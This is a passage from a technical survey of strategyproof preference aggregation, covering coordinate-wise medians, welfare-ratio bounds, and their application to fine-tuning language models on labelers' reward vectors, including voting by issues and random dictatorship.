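| 5 of 9 | 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 9 | 22 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 7 of 9 | 25 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 8 of 9 | 30 | 1.43 | 3.50 |
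| 9 of 9 | 37 | 1.76 | 8.00 |

A requirement of six gives up little welfare, while unanimity can give up a great deal. However, social cost measures only how far the outcome is from people's ideal points, so it leaves out other reasons for keeping the default, such as the risk of changing a policy that works.

### Treating people unequally, or at random

Rules that aren't anonymous can have a lower ratio in small groups. Jia's example has four people with ideal points (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The lower median is (0, 0, 0), which has a social cost of 6 + √3, while (1, 1, 1) has a social cost of 3√3. The ratio is (1 + 2√3)/3, or about 1.49, so with three or more coordinates, no coordinate-wise median for four people can guarantee a lower ratio.

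Counting one of the four people twice reduces the worst-case ratio to √2, or about 1.41. There are then five reports, so each coordinate has a single middle value. If the person at (1, 1, 1) is counted twice, the outcome is that point. If the person at (2, 0, 0) is counted twice, the outcome is (1, 0, 0) and the ratio for this group is 1.33.

This advantage disappears as the population grows. To prove this, Jia assumes for contradiction that some strategyproof rules have a lower ratio than the median's limit in arbitrarily large groups, and uses them to construct a rule for a small group. Jia fills most places in a large group with random copies of the small group's reports and gives fixed reports to a limited number of unusually influential places, so that the outcome hardly depends on the random draw. The average outcome gives an anonymous strategyproof rule for the small group with the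 same low ratio, which Jia's first result rules out. Together with Gravin and Jia's bound, this makes 1.55 the best guarantee that any deterministic strategyproof rules can offer across all group sizes and numbers of coordinates.

Randomness helps mostly when there are few coordinates. Barak (2026) proved in *Facility Location Mechanism Design* that, in the plane, taking the coordinate-wise median along randomly rotated axes lowers the expected ratio to 4/π, or about 1.27. With many coordinates, the worst case is between about 1.41 and 1.55, so there is much less to gain.

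### Does distance measure welfare?

All these ratios measure welfare by adding up distances, which favours medians. Suppose ten people are choosing a single weight. Six want 0 and four want 1, so the median is 0 and the mean is 0.4.

| Outcome | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Distance of the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 (mean) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
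| 0.5 (midpoint) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Each of the three outcomes is the best on one measure. Inviting more people doesn't make the median and the mean converge. If 6,000 people want 0 and 4,000 want 1, the median is still 0 and the mean is still 0.4. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the population's median, but the minority has just as little effect on that median.

The median also doesn't depend on how far away the minority is. If the four people wanted 10 instead of 1, the mean would rise to 4, but the median would stay at 0. It would still minimise the sum of distances, because each step upwards moves the outcome closer to four people and further from six by the same amount. In the sum of squares, by contrast, a step counts for more when someone is already far from the outcome.

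We can't infer which measure is right from people's behaviour under these rules, because someone whose loss is their distance from the outcome ranks outcomes the same way as someone whose loss is the square of that distance. The coordinate-wise median is therefore strategyproof in both cases. Choosing a measure means deciding how to compare a large loss for a few people with small losses for many, which is an ethical question.

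People at the same distance from the outcome can also lose different amounts. Suppose each of the four people who want 1 loses w times as much per unit of distance as each of the other six. The group's total loss is then 4w at 0 and 6 at 1. With w = 3, the loss at the median, 0, is twice the minimum, and with w = 30 it is 20 times the minimum. The guarantee of 1.55 therefore holds only if a unit of distance matters equally to everyone. Otherwise, this ratio has no upper limit.

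Asking people how much they care doesn't solve this, because everyone would have a reason to exaggerate if doing so brought the outcome closer to their ideal point. A designer can instead count some people's reports more than once, based on evidence that participants don't control, such as how much the decision affects each person. Counting each of the four people's reports twice gives them eight reports against six, which changes the median to 1. The rule remains strategyproof if the designer sets these weights independently of the reports.

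The problem is worse when the designer must choose from a fixed list of vectors. *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026) cites proofs that no deterministic strategyproof rule can then guarantee a ratio below 3, even on a line. Suppose the only options are 0 and 2, and one person wants 0.99 while another wants 2. The total distance from what they want is 2.99 if the rule chooses 0 and 1.01 if it chooses 2. If the two people want 0 and 1.01 instead, these totals swap. In both cases the first person prefers 0 and the second prefers 2. With two options, a strategyproof rule can respond only to which one each person prefers, so it must make the same choice both times. In one of the two cases, that choice gives a total distance almost three times that of the alternative.

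### Bounds for three measures

The next table gives the worst-case ratio of the coordinate-wise median on each measure when all people count equally and distance is Euclidean.

| Measure | One coordinate | Two coordinates | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances | 1 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Sum of squared distances | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance of the worst-off person | 2 | 2 | At most 2.41 |

The sum of squared distances to the median is at most twice the sum to the mean. This bound follows from the inequality behind Gershkov and colleagues' 50% efficiency guarantee. Papers often take the square root of the sum first, which lowers the bound from 2 to √2. For the worst-off person, the limit of 1 + √2, or about 2.41, follows from Hastings' bounds.

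No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 on either of the last two measures. Suppose two people have different ideal points. If the rule selects a point y other than the second person's ideal point, the outcome must stay at y when the first person's ideal point moves there, as in the earlier proof about coalitions. So there is always a profile in which one person gets exactly what they want and the other gets no concession. Choosing the midpoint instead would halve both the worst-off person's distance and the sum of squared distances.

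*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) studies a random rule that does better than the median on squared distances. The rule selects the mean with probability 1/2 and otherwise a random person's report. Its expected sum of squares is 1.5 times the lowest possible, for any group and any number of coordinates. In the group of ten, that is 3.6, compared with 4 for the median. The worst-off person's expected distance can be as high as 2 − 1/n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of people.

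This rule is strategyproof because any lie might become the outcome. If someone moves their report by a distance s, the mean moves by s/n, which reduces their expected distance by at most s/(2n). But with probability 1/(2n), the rule selects their own report, now s away from their ideal point, which adds an expected loss of s/(2n). The gain therefore can't exceed the loss, but this holds only for people who care about expected distance. If someone's loss grows with the square of the distance, a small enough lie can benefit them, because the penalty is proportional to s² while the gain is roughly proportional to s. The rule also has little protection against sabotage, since it uses the mean half the time.

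A group that can't agree on a measure can still rely on Hastings' bound of 3, which applies to every norm of members' distances that treats the members alike, including the total distance of the worst-off tenth. With two coordinates, the bound is 2.

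## Fine-tuning a model on the median of reward vectors

In RLHF, a developer uses the combined vector as a reward function, trains a language model to score well on it, and releases the model. People care about how the model behaves, so a rule can still give them a reason to lie about their own vectors even if lying never brings the combined vector closer to what they want.

The developer also has only a noisy estimate of each person's reward vector, fitted to that person's comparisons of responses. These people are called *labelers*.

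### From the vector to the model's behaviour

A model's *policy* is its rule for choosing responses. Let z be the average of the feature lists φ of the model's responses. A person with reward vector θ gets utility θ·z from the model. If the combined vector is μ, fine-tuning adjusts the policy to maximize μ·z.

Suppose three people submit reward vectors and training can reach any z of length one.

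| Person | Reward vector | Utility if Nia is honest | Utility if Nia reports (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nia | (10, 10) | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| Oto | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Pam | (2, 10) | 10.2 | 8.5 |

If everyone is honest, the coordinate-wise median is (2, 10). The best z points in the same direction, so it is (0.20, 0.98). If Nia reports (2, 2) instead, the median becomes (2, 2) and z becomes (0.71, 0.71), which is Nia's favourite of all the policies the model could learn.

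Her lie increases the distance between the combined vector and her own from 8 to 11.3. Under the earlier assumption that people want the combined vector close to theirs, this would leave her worse off. But the model has to trade one feature against the other, so she cares about the ratio of the two weights, and she wants them equal. She can't raise the first weight above 2 because of the other reports, so she makes the weights equal by understating the second.

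Nia gains nothing from the lie if the reachable values of z fill a box. Suppose each feature can take any value from −1 to 1, regardless of the other's value. The medians (2, 10) and (2, 2) then both lead to z = (1, 1), and Nia's utility is 20 either way. Training pushes every feature with a positive median to its maximum and every feature with a negative median to its minimum, so only the signs matter. As with the median on a line, nobody can flip a sign in their own favour by exaggerating.

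The box assumption is demanding. With ten features, it requires that the model be able to reach all 1,024 combinations of extremes, such as being as brief and as thorough as possible at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues worked out what a model can reach when each of its decisions is a choice between two options. Each decision contributes a line segment in the direction of the difference between the two options' features, and adding up the segments gives a shape called a zonotope. The zonotope is a box along the original axes only if the options in each decision differ on a single feature, whereas two kidney patients usually differ on several.

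The assumption also removes most of the reason for collecting weights. In a box, the vectors (0.01, 100) and (100, 0.01) produce the same model, so the developer could just ask people whether they want more or less of each feature.

### Exaggerating on a single feature

In standard RLHF, developers train a model to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty, so the length of the combined vector matters as well as its direction.

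Suppose a model chooses between two responses that it was equally likely to give before training. If the combined reward for the first response is higher by some gap, the trained model gives that response with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−gap/β))

Let β be 1, and suppose three people would set the gap at 0, 1 and 3. The median is 1, so the model gives the first response 73% of the time. The person at 1 wants the model to give the better response every time. By reporting 3, they raise the median to 3 and the probability of the first response to 95%.

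Earlier sections showed that a median on a line is strategyproof when each person's ideal outcome is their own number. This median is also on a line, but that condition fails because anyone who prefers the first response wants the gap to be as large as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that a person's welfare never falls as the developer scales up a model that uses their own vector. People gain less from exaggerating when the penalty is weaker. With β at 0.1, the model trained on the median of honest reports already gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time.

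### How one labeler can steer ordinary RLHF

Many proposals for handling disagreement train the model to maximise the labelers' total reported utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a two-labeler example that this gives labelers an incentive to lie. One labeler, Tom, has reward vector (1, 0), and the other, Uma, has (0, 1). The model can give response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0).

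If Tom and Uma both report honestly, a scores 1 in total and b scores 0.75, so the model learns to give a, and each of them gets a utility of 0.5. Suppose Tom instead reports (1, −1), as though he disliked the feature that Uma values. The reports then add up to (1, 0), so a scores 0.5 and b scores 0.75. The model learns to give b, which raises Tom's utility to 0.75 and lowers Uma's to 0. Limiting everyone's report to length one doesn't prevent this, because reporting (0.71, −0.71) still gets Tom b.

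They give a similar example for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains the model to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. There too, a labeler gains by pretending to dislike a feature, because this makes them look worst off.

A false report can harm others far more than it benefits the liar. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, ten people have the reward vector (1, 0, 0) and an eleventh, Vic, has (0, 1, 0), so nobody values the third feature. Response a has features of about (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has about (0, 0.01, 0.99995). If everyone reports honestly, the model learns a, which gives the ten people almost 1 each and Vic nothing. If Vic instead reports (0, 0, 10), the total reported rewards are 9.9990 for a and 9.9995 for b. The model then learns b, so Vic gains 0.01 and each of the others drops from almost 1 to about 0.

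Vic can do this only because he may report a vector as long as the other ten combined. If each report's length were limited to one, he could add at most 1 to the score of b, and a would win easily. The coordinate-wise median stops him even without a limit, since it is (1, 0, 0) whatever he reports.

### Why a strategyproof method can lose almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a training method is strategyproof, meaning that no labeler can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case it achieves only about 1/k of the highest possible total utility, where k is the number of labelers.

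The proof gives each response its own feature, so a reward vector is a list of scores, one per response, and labelers can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof training method then acts as a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either be dictatorial or have at most two possible outcomes.

Suppose the method is dictatorial and there are ten labelers. The dictator scores response a at 1 and response b at 0.99, while the other nine score a at almost 0 and b at 1. The method picks a, whose total score is about 1, even though b's total is 9.99. A method that can only ever pick one of two responses can do just as badly, because everyone may agree on a third.

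Choosing at random doesn't help in the worst case either. Suppose each of the ten labelers has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all score the same response b at 0.99. The total for b is 9.9, while each favourite's total is about 1. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that any random rule that resists manipulation must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed responses. No dictator picks b, and if many responses could have been the one everyone scores at 0.99, the two-response rules will rarely pick it.

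The coordinate-wise median's guarantee of 1.55 doesn't conflict with this result. The guarantee is for distances from people's ideal points to the combined vector. The k-fold proof lets people have any ranking of outcomes, but some rankings are impossible when people rank by distance. The reachable values of z also don't form a box in that proof, because a policy that mixes responses produces features that always add up to 1.

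### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method assumes that the reachable values of z form a box. The MLEs (*maximum likelihood estimates*) in its name are the labelers' fitted reward vectors.

1. Fit a reward vector to each labeler's comparisons separately.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, an ellipsoid that very probably contains the labeler's true vector. It is narrow in directions that the comparisons tested well and wide in the others.
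3. Pick one vector from each region and take the coordinate-wise median. Do this for every possible selection, and collect all the medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians.
5. Train the model to follow the policy with the highest score.

Suppose there is one feature, with values from −1 to 1, and the confidence regions for three labelers' weights are −0.9 to −0.3, −0.1 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.6. The median weight could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Setting the feature to 1 could give a reward as low as −0.1, and setting it to −1 could give one as low as −0.5, so the method chooses 0, which guarantees a reward of 0. If more comparisons narrow the middle region to between 0.1 and 0.5, the median must be at least 0.1 and the method chooses 1. The method therefore leaves a feature at 0 until the confidence regions are narrow enough to show whether the median is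 positive or negative.

If the developer knew everyone's reward vector exactly, this method would be strategyproof, for the reason given earlier about boxes. Because the estimates are noisy, labelers have a small incentive to exaggerate. For example, a simpler rule might take the median of the fitted weights without using confidence regions. Rosa's true weight on a feature is 0.1. One of the two other labelers strongly favors the feature and the other strongly opposes it, so Rosa's estimated weight is the median. She answers 100 comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 on the feature.

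If she answers honestly, she picks the response with more of the feature 52.5% of the time. There is a 27% chance that, over all her comparisons, she picks the response with less of it more often, which gives her fitted weight the wrong sign. If she answers as though her weight were 2, she picks the response with more of the feature 88% of the time, and the sign is practically certain to be right. This raises her expected utility from about 0.04 to 0.10. Nobody in her position could gain more than about 0.07, whatever their true weight, and four times as many comparisons would halve that maximum.

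### What the bounds amount to

For the full method, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler's gain from misreporting is at most

C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labelers, n the number of comparisons that each one makes, and C a constant. The *coverage coefficient* κ measures how well a labeler's comparisons test the behaviours that the model could learn:

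κ = the maximum over reachable z of √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z)

Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the labeler's comparisons, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose there are ten features, each ranging from −1 to 1, and the differences vary independently across features with an average square of 1. Then κ is √10, or 3.16. If that average is 0.01 for one feature, κ rises to 10.4 and the limit on lying more than triples. Labelers' answers don't affect κ, but a developer can make it large by asking too few questions about a feature.

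The second bound compares the model with the one that would give labelers the highest average utility. If everyone is honest, the average loss is at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures coverage for the best policy alone, taking the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The same bound holds if people exaggerate as Rosa does, since this only makes the signs of their weights easier to detect. Both bounds also extend to tasks in which the model takes many steps.

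The next table evaluates these formulas for ten features, δ = 5%, C = 1 and the even coverage just described. If reward vectors have length one, neither a liar's gain nor the average loss can exceed 6.3 in any case.

| Labelers | Comparisons each | Limit on a liar's gain | Loss from using the median | Loss from estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 66 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 6.6 |
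| 1,000 | 400 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 705 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 71 |

Even in the second row, the welfare bound is higher than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Recruiting more labelers makes the bound worse unless each of them also answers many more questions. The true constant is also less favourable, since it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This is because someone with strong preferences gives almost the same answers whether their weights are large or very large. The factor is about 26 in this example, so even if the rest of the constant is 1, limiting a liar's gain to 0.1 would take more than 11 million comparisons per person.

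These are upper limits, and the real losses may be much smaller. The factor of k in the estimation term comes from replacing the labelers' vectors one at a time and adding up the effects. It looks avoidable, at least when coverage is even, because the median's error on a coordinate is never larger than the largest error in any labeler's number on that coordinate, however many labelers there are. Using this fact would cut the 66 in the first row to about 2.1. The formulas are therefore better evidence of how the incentive to lie shrinks with more data than of how much data a developer needs.

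### When the median is far from the mean

Total utility depends on the mean reward vector, because the sum of θ·z over k people is k times the dot product of the mean θ and z. A model trained on the median can therefore come close to maximizing total utility only if the median leads to behaviour similar to what the mean would produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that their method converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow.

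The preprint bases this on a lemma about how people's values are distributed. According to the lemma, if reward vectors are independent draws from a sub-Gaussian distribution (roughly, one whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's), the gap between the median and the mean shrinks towards zero as labelers are added. That doesn't follow if the distribution is lopsided.

Suppose three people's weights on the first feature are −1, −1 and +10, and the feature can take any value from −1 to 1. The median weight is −1 and the mean is 2.67, so a model trained on the median would favour low values of the feature, while one trained on the mean would favour high values.

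| Weight on the feature | Utility at −1, chosen by the median | Utility at +1, chosen by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| +10 | −10 | 10 |
| Total | −8 | 8 |

The median loses 16 in total, or 5.33 per person, and adding people in the same proportions doesn't reduce the loss per person. Limiting the weights doesn't make the lemma true, because a distribution with only two values is already sub-Gaussian.

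The error in the proof is in its estimate of how likely the median is to land a given distance from the mean. For that to happen, at least half the labelers must be at least that far from the mean on the same side. The proof relies on this becoming less likely as the group grows, which is true only if less than half of the population is that far out on that side, but here two thirds of the population is 3.67 below the mean.

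The argument works if the distribution is symmetric on every feature. In a box, it also works if the median and the mean have the same sign on each feature. Both conditions can fail when a minority cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

### Experiments with language models

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on the coordinate-wise median of people's reward vectors. The closest experiment, in Hao and Duan's *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), used a median of single numbers. Simulated workers judged whether a radio channel was busy or idle, and each reported a probability for every prompt. The platform combined the reports into training labels and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

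They scored each method by how often the fine-tuned model was right on test prompts that the original GPT-2 got wrong. The median did better than the other existing methods but worse than a rule they designed, which lowers a worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of their reports. With squared error, a worker minimizes their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Cruder scores can reward misreporting. In one of their examples, with fixed thresholds for accuracy, a worker who is 60% sure doubles their expected weight by claiming to be 80% sure.

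The median lost because it doesn't learn which workers are most accurate, but the winning rule depends on finding out later whether the channel was busy. When people disagree about values, no later measurement shows who was right. The workers in this model also wanted influence or pay, and had no stake in how the language model behaved. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a median of reward vectors would perform.

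### Do people manipulate feedback?

Paid workers do misreport when it benefits them. Hao and Duan cite two studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which many workers gave false answers to screening questions about things like their demographics or experience. They did so to qualify for better-paid work, which is a different motive from wanting to change a model's values.

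People with that second motive can exploit ordinary RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews evidence that pooling everyone's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which scores each response by how often it beats the others. Labelers can gain under this rule by misreporting, for example by voting against a strong rival of their favourite response even when they think the rival is good.

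People can sometimes manipulate a result without giving false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates attacks on data from LMArena, a site that ranks language models by letting people vote between two models' answers. In one attack, the manipulator finds the language in which a chosen model ranks highest and adds as many as 10,000 copies of real votes in that language, about 10% of the dataset. The study doesn't report that anyone has exploited this weakness. The prompts in the copied votes can also bias later tests that reuse them.

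No median of reward vectors prevents this kind of attack, because strategyproofness only covers how people answer a given set of questions. Labelers who can write their own prompts also influence which situations the developer trains and tests the model on. For the incentive bound to apply, the developer should choose the comparisons, or at least assign them at random.

### When there is no stable vector to report

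All these results assume that each labeler has a true θ. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many responses in RLHF data don't reflect a genuine preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Others form a view on the spot, influenced by the question's wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labelers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but are less sure about contested judgments, such as those about harm or political neutrality.

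They tested two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. In 18.6% of cases, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators held the same views as the others and their answers only had more random noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less.

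Fitting produces a vector for everyone, including people with no view, and their fitted weights can change the sign of the median. Suppose 40 of 100 labelers want more of some feature, 20 want less and 40 have no opinion. If the last 40 split evenly, the fitted weights are positive for 60 people and negative for 40, and the median has the right sign. If the wording leads 32 of them to lean against the feature, the count becomes 48 to 52 and the sign flips. A strategyproof rule offers no protection here because nobody has lied.

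Removing inconsistent labelers can give strategic people another reason to exaggerate. If Rosa, whose true weight is 0.1, answered honestly, she would contradict herself about half the time when shown the same comparison twice. Pretending that her weight is 2 would cut this to 21%, so a filter would be more likely to remove her if she told the truth.

Consistency checks also don't detect when people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both may answer consistently, but the median for helpfulness combines weights on two different qualities.

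### Paying for honest answers

The main alternative to a median is to charge participants money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Haoran Sun and colleagues that adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory to fine-tuning. In its basic form, the developer trains the model that maximises total reported utility, then charges each person for the utility that everyone else loses because that person took part.

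Suppose Tom and Uma's utilities are in dollars. If Tom is honest, the model gives Uma's preferred response anyway, so he pays nothing and keeps his 0.5. If he lies, Uma loses 0.5 and he pays that amount, which leaves him with 0.25. For the weights −1, −1 and +10, the mechanism sets the feature to +1, as the mean does. The person with weight +10 pays 4, because the other two would have had a total utility of 2 without that person and now have −2. The change is worth 20 to the person who pays, and the total utility is the highest possible. The k-fold lower bound doesn't apply because it covers only methods without payments.

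This works only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A rich person who cares a little can outbid a poor person who cares a lot, which many people would find unacceptable in decisions about a model's values. The developer also has to charge labelers, or deduct the charges from their wages.

Another approach, *peer prediction*, pays labelers according to how their answers relate to other people's. One version, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks each person to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer, so the method suits subjective questions. But the payment has to outweigh whatever a labeler hopes to gain from changing the model. That may be easy with a crowdworker who has no stake in the outcome, but very expensive with an advocacy group heavily invested in it.

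## Voting on a model's decisions instead of on reward vectors

People care about what the trained model does, so Wojtowicz and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, have them vote on its decisions instead of combining their reward vectors. Each decision is a *query*, a choice between two options, such as two responses to a prompt or two kidney patients.

### A model's impact

Write α for the first response's features minus the second's. A person with reward vector θ prefers the first response if θ·α is positive, and the size of θ·α is how much they care. If the model gives the first response with probability p, the person's expected gain over a coin flip is θ·α × (p − 1/2). Their welfare is the average of this gain over all the queries the model meets after release. Since θ is the same for every query, it can come outside the average:

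welfare = θ·ψ, where ψ = the average of α × (p − 1/2)

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's *impact*. It has one number per feature, and two models with the same impact are equally good for everybody.

Nia, Oto and Pam from the previous section have reward vectors (10, 10), (1, 0) and (2, 10). Suppose the model receives two queries equally often, with α = (4, −2) for query A and (−2, 4) for query B. Always giving the first response to A adds 1/2 × 1/2 × (4, −2) = (1, −0.5) to the impact. Always giving the second adds (−1, 0.5), and mixing the two adds a point in between. The possible contributions from query A therefore form a line segment through the origin. Those from query B form another, from (0.5, −1) to (−0.5, 1).

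The impact is the sum of one point from each segment. To draw every possible impact, slide the centre of the second segment along the first. It sweeps out a diamond with these corners:

| Response to A | Response to B | Impact | Nia's welfare | Oto's welfare | Pam's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |
| First | Second | (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 1.5 | −12 |
| Second | First | (−1.5, 1.5) | 0 | −1.5 | 12 |
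| Second | Second | (−0.5, −0.5) | −10 | −0.5 | −6 |

A third query would add a third segment and could turn the diamond into a hexagon. For any number of queries, the result is a zonotope, which is symmetric about the origin because reversing every answer reverses the impact. Welfare is linear in the impact, so some corner always gives the highest total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that a model with finite weights can reach every impact inside the zonotope but can only approach the corners, because it never answers with complete certainty.

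### One vote per query

The coordinate-wise median of the three honest reports is (2, 10). A model trained on it would give the second response to query A and the first to query B, leaving Nia with a welfare of 0. Her earlier lie, (2, 2), would make the model give the first response to both queries and raise her welfare to 10.

Nia has no need to lie if the group votes on each query. Nia and Oto outvote Pam on A, and Nia and Pam outvote Oto on B, so honest votes already produce the first response to both queries.

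Wojtowicz and colleagues call this *voting by issues*. Each person votes +1 if they prefer the first response and −1 if they prefer the second. For each query, the designer chooses a function f that turns the votes into a number from −1 to 1, and the model gives the first response with probability (1 + f)/2. If everyone votes the same way, f must equal that vote, and changing a vote from −1 to +1 must never lower f. Majority rule meets these conditions, as does a rule that gives a cautious response unless three quarters of the group want the other one.

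The proof of strategyproofness is short. Since p − 1/2 equals f/2, a person's welfare is

1/2 × the average of f × (θ·α)

When θ·α is positive on a query, a voter with reward vector θ wants f to be as high as possible, and voting +1 does the most to raise it. When θ·α is negative, they want f to be as low as possible, and voting −1 does the most to lower it. So an honest vote is best on every query, whatever the others do, and reporting θ truthfully casts all those votes at once. Multiplying θ by 100 doesn't change any vote, so exaggerating doesn't help.

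This applies the box argument for generalized median voter schemes to answers instead of features. If each query has its own axis, running from "always the second response" to "always the first", the possible sets of answers fill a cube, whatever the features are. The zonotope is the projection of this cube into feature space. Each person's welfare is a sum with one term per axis, so preferences are separable. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, by contrast, requires the features themselves to fill a box, which they rarely do.

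The winning answers may not fit any single reward vector. The developer can still train one model whose impact is as close as they like to that of the winning answers, so each person gets almost the same average welfare as those answers would give them. The model's answers to particular queries may differ from the ones the group voted for.

Voting by issues doesn't account for how much people care. In the earlier example of three proposals, honest majority votes reject all three, although everybody would gain if they all passed. So a group can sometimes profit by trading votes, even though no individual can profit by lying.

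### Random dictatorship in a single model

Another rule in this family sets f to a weighted average of the votes. With equal weights, if two thirds of people prefer a response, the model gives it two thirds of the time. Drawing one person at random for each query and answering as they would has the same effect, so this rule is a *random dictatorship*. A lie changes the answer only if the liar is drawn, and then the liar gets an answer they like less.

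The developer can train a single model instead of holding a lottery or training a model for each person. In our example, two of the three people prefer the first response to each query. A model with reward vector (0.35, 0.35) scores the first response to either query 0.7 higher than the second, so it gives the first response 67% of the time. With more queries than features, a single model generally can't match every percentage, but it can match the lottery's impact, or come as close as the developer likes if that impact is on the edge of the zonotope.

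Randomizing gives the three people a total welfare of 5.5 here, compared with 16.5 under majority voting. It can also be worse than a coin flip, which gives a total of 0. Suppose there is one query with a single feature, α is 1, and three people's weights are −1, −1 and +10. The model gives the first response a third of the time, for a total of 8 × (1/3 − 1/2) = −1.33. Always giving the first response would produce a total of 4.

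A random dictatorship can also miss a compromise that helps everyone. On queries A and B, suppose one person has reward vector (2.1, −1.9) and two people have (−0.9, 1.1). Giving the first response to both queries would be worth 0.1 to each of them. But the first person prefers the first response to A and the second to B, while the other two prefer the reverse. Letting a randomly drawn person decide gives a total of 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same construction to prove that, for any fixed weights, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best total.

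A random dictatorship has no guaranteed minimum share of the best total welfare here, because welfare is measured relative to a coin flip and can be negative. If nobody's utility could be negative, a random dictatorship among k people would always achieve at least 1/k of the best total, because each person's favourite outcome is worth at least as much to them as any other outcome. But Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss is small when everyone's reward vector is close to the average.

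### The loss on real preferences

They measured the loss on four sets of human choices. The first two are the kidney and Moral Machine data described earlier. The third comes from 19 people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a food-donation programme, who each made 45 choices about who should receive food. The fourth is Community Alignment, in which people chose between language model responses; they kept 2,387 of its annotators. A method similar to the one in *From Weights to Words* reduced each pair of responses to differences on 15 interpretable scales.

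| Data | Numbers in each vector | Majority's average lead, in percentage points | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 7 | 52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 41 | 41.8% |

The last column compares an equal-weight random dictatorship with the model that maximizes total welfare. The loss is larger where people disagree more, but no group comes near the worst case.

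These figures probably overstate the welfare lost to strategyproofness, because the tests didn't include majority voting on each query. If everyone cares equally about a query that splits the group 80 to 20, majority voting achieves the highest possible total welfare, while a random dictatorship achieves only 60% of it. Majority voting would lose welfare only on queries where a minority cares much more than the majority.

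Some Community Alignment annotators ended up worse off than with coin flips, both under the random dictatorship and under the model that maximized total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore also tested models that maximize total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. This amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, which protects them but can bring back the incentive to lie. Setting the minimum as high as possible makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim, and it is one of the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed labelers can manipulate.

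### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof?

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels and fits one reward vector, can be strategyproof. This is compatible with the previous section because the results rest on different assumptions.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, the average of α × (the model's probability of giving the first response) equals the average of α × (the share of labels that favour it). If the training queries have the same distribution as the queries after release, the fitted model has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking a random labeler and copying their choice. If labelers also always choose the response they prefer, this procedure is voting by issues. It is a random dictatorship if each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every query.

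In the previous section's example, Tom prefers response b and Uma prefers a, so a model fitted to their pooled labels gives each response half the time. The most Tom can do to favor b is choose it, which is also his honest answer. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' version, the developer instead fits a reward vector to each labeler and adds the vectors. The strength of Tom's reported preferences then affects the result, which is why his earlier lie works.

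Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy, exaggerating always helps a labeler, no matter how far they take it. For example, if labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeler whose rewards for two responses differ by 1 picks the better one only 73% of the time. By always picking it, one of three labelers can raise the model's probability of giving that response by 9 percentage points. However, many labelers would consider it honest to consistently choose the response they prefer.

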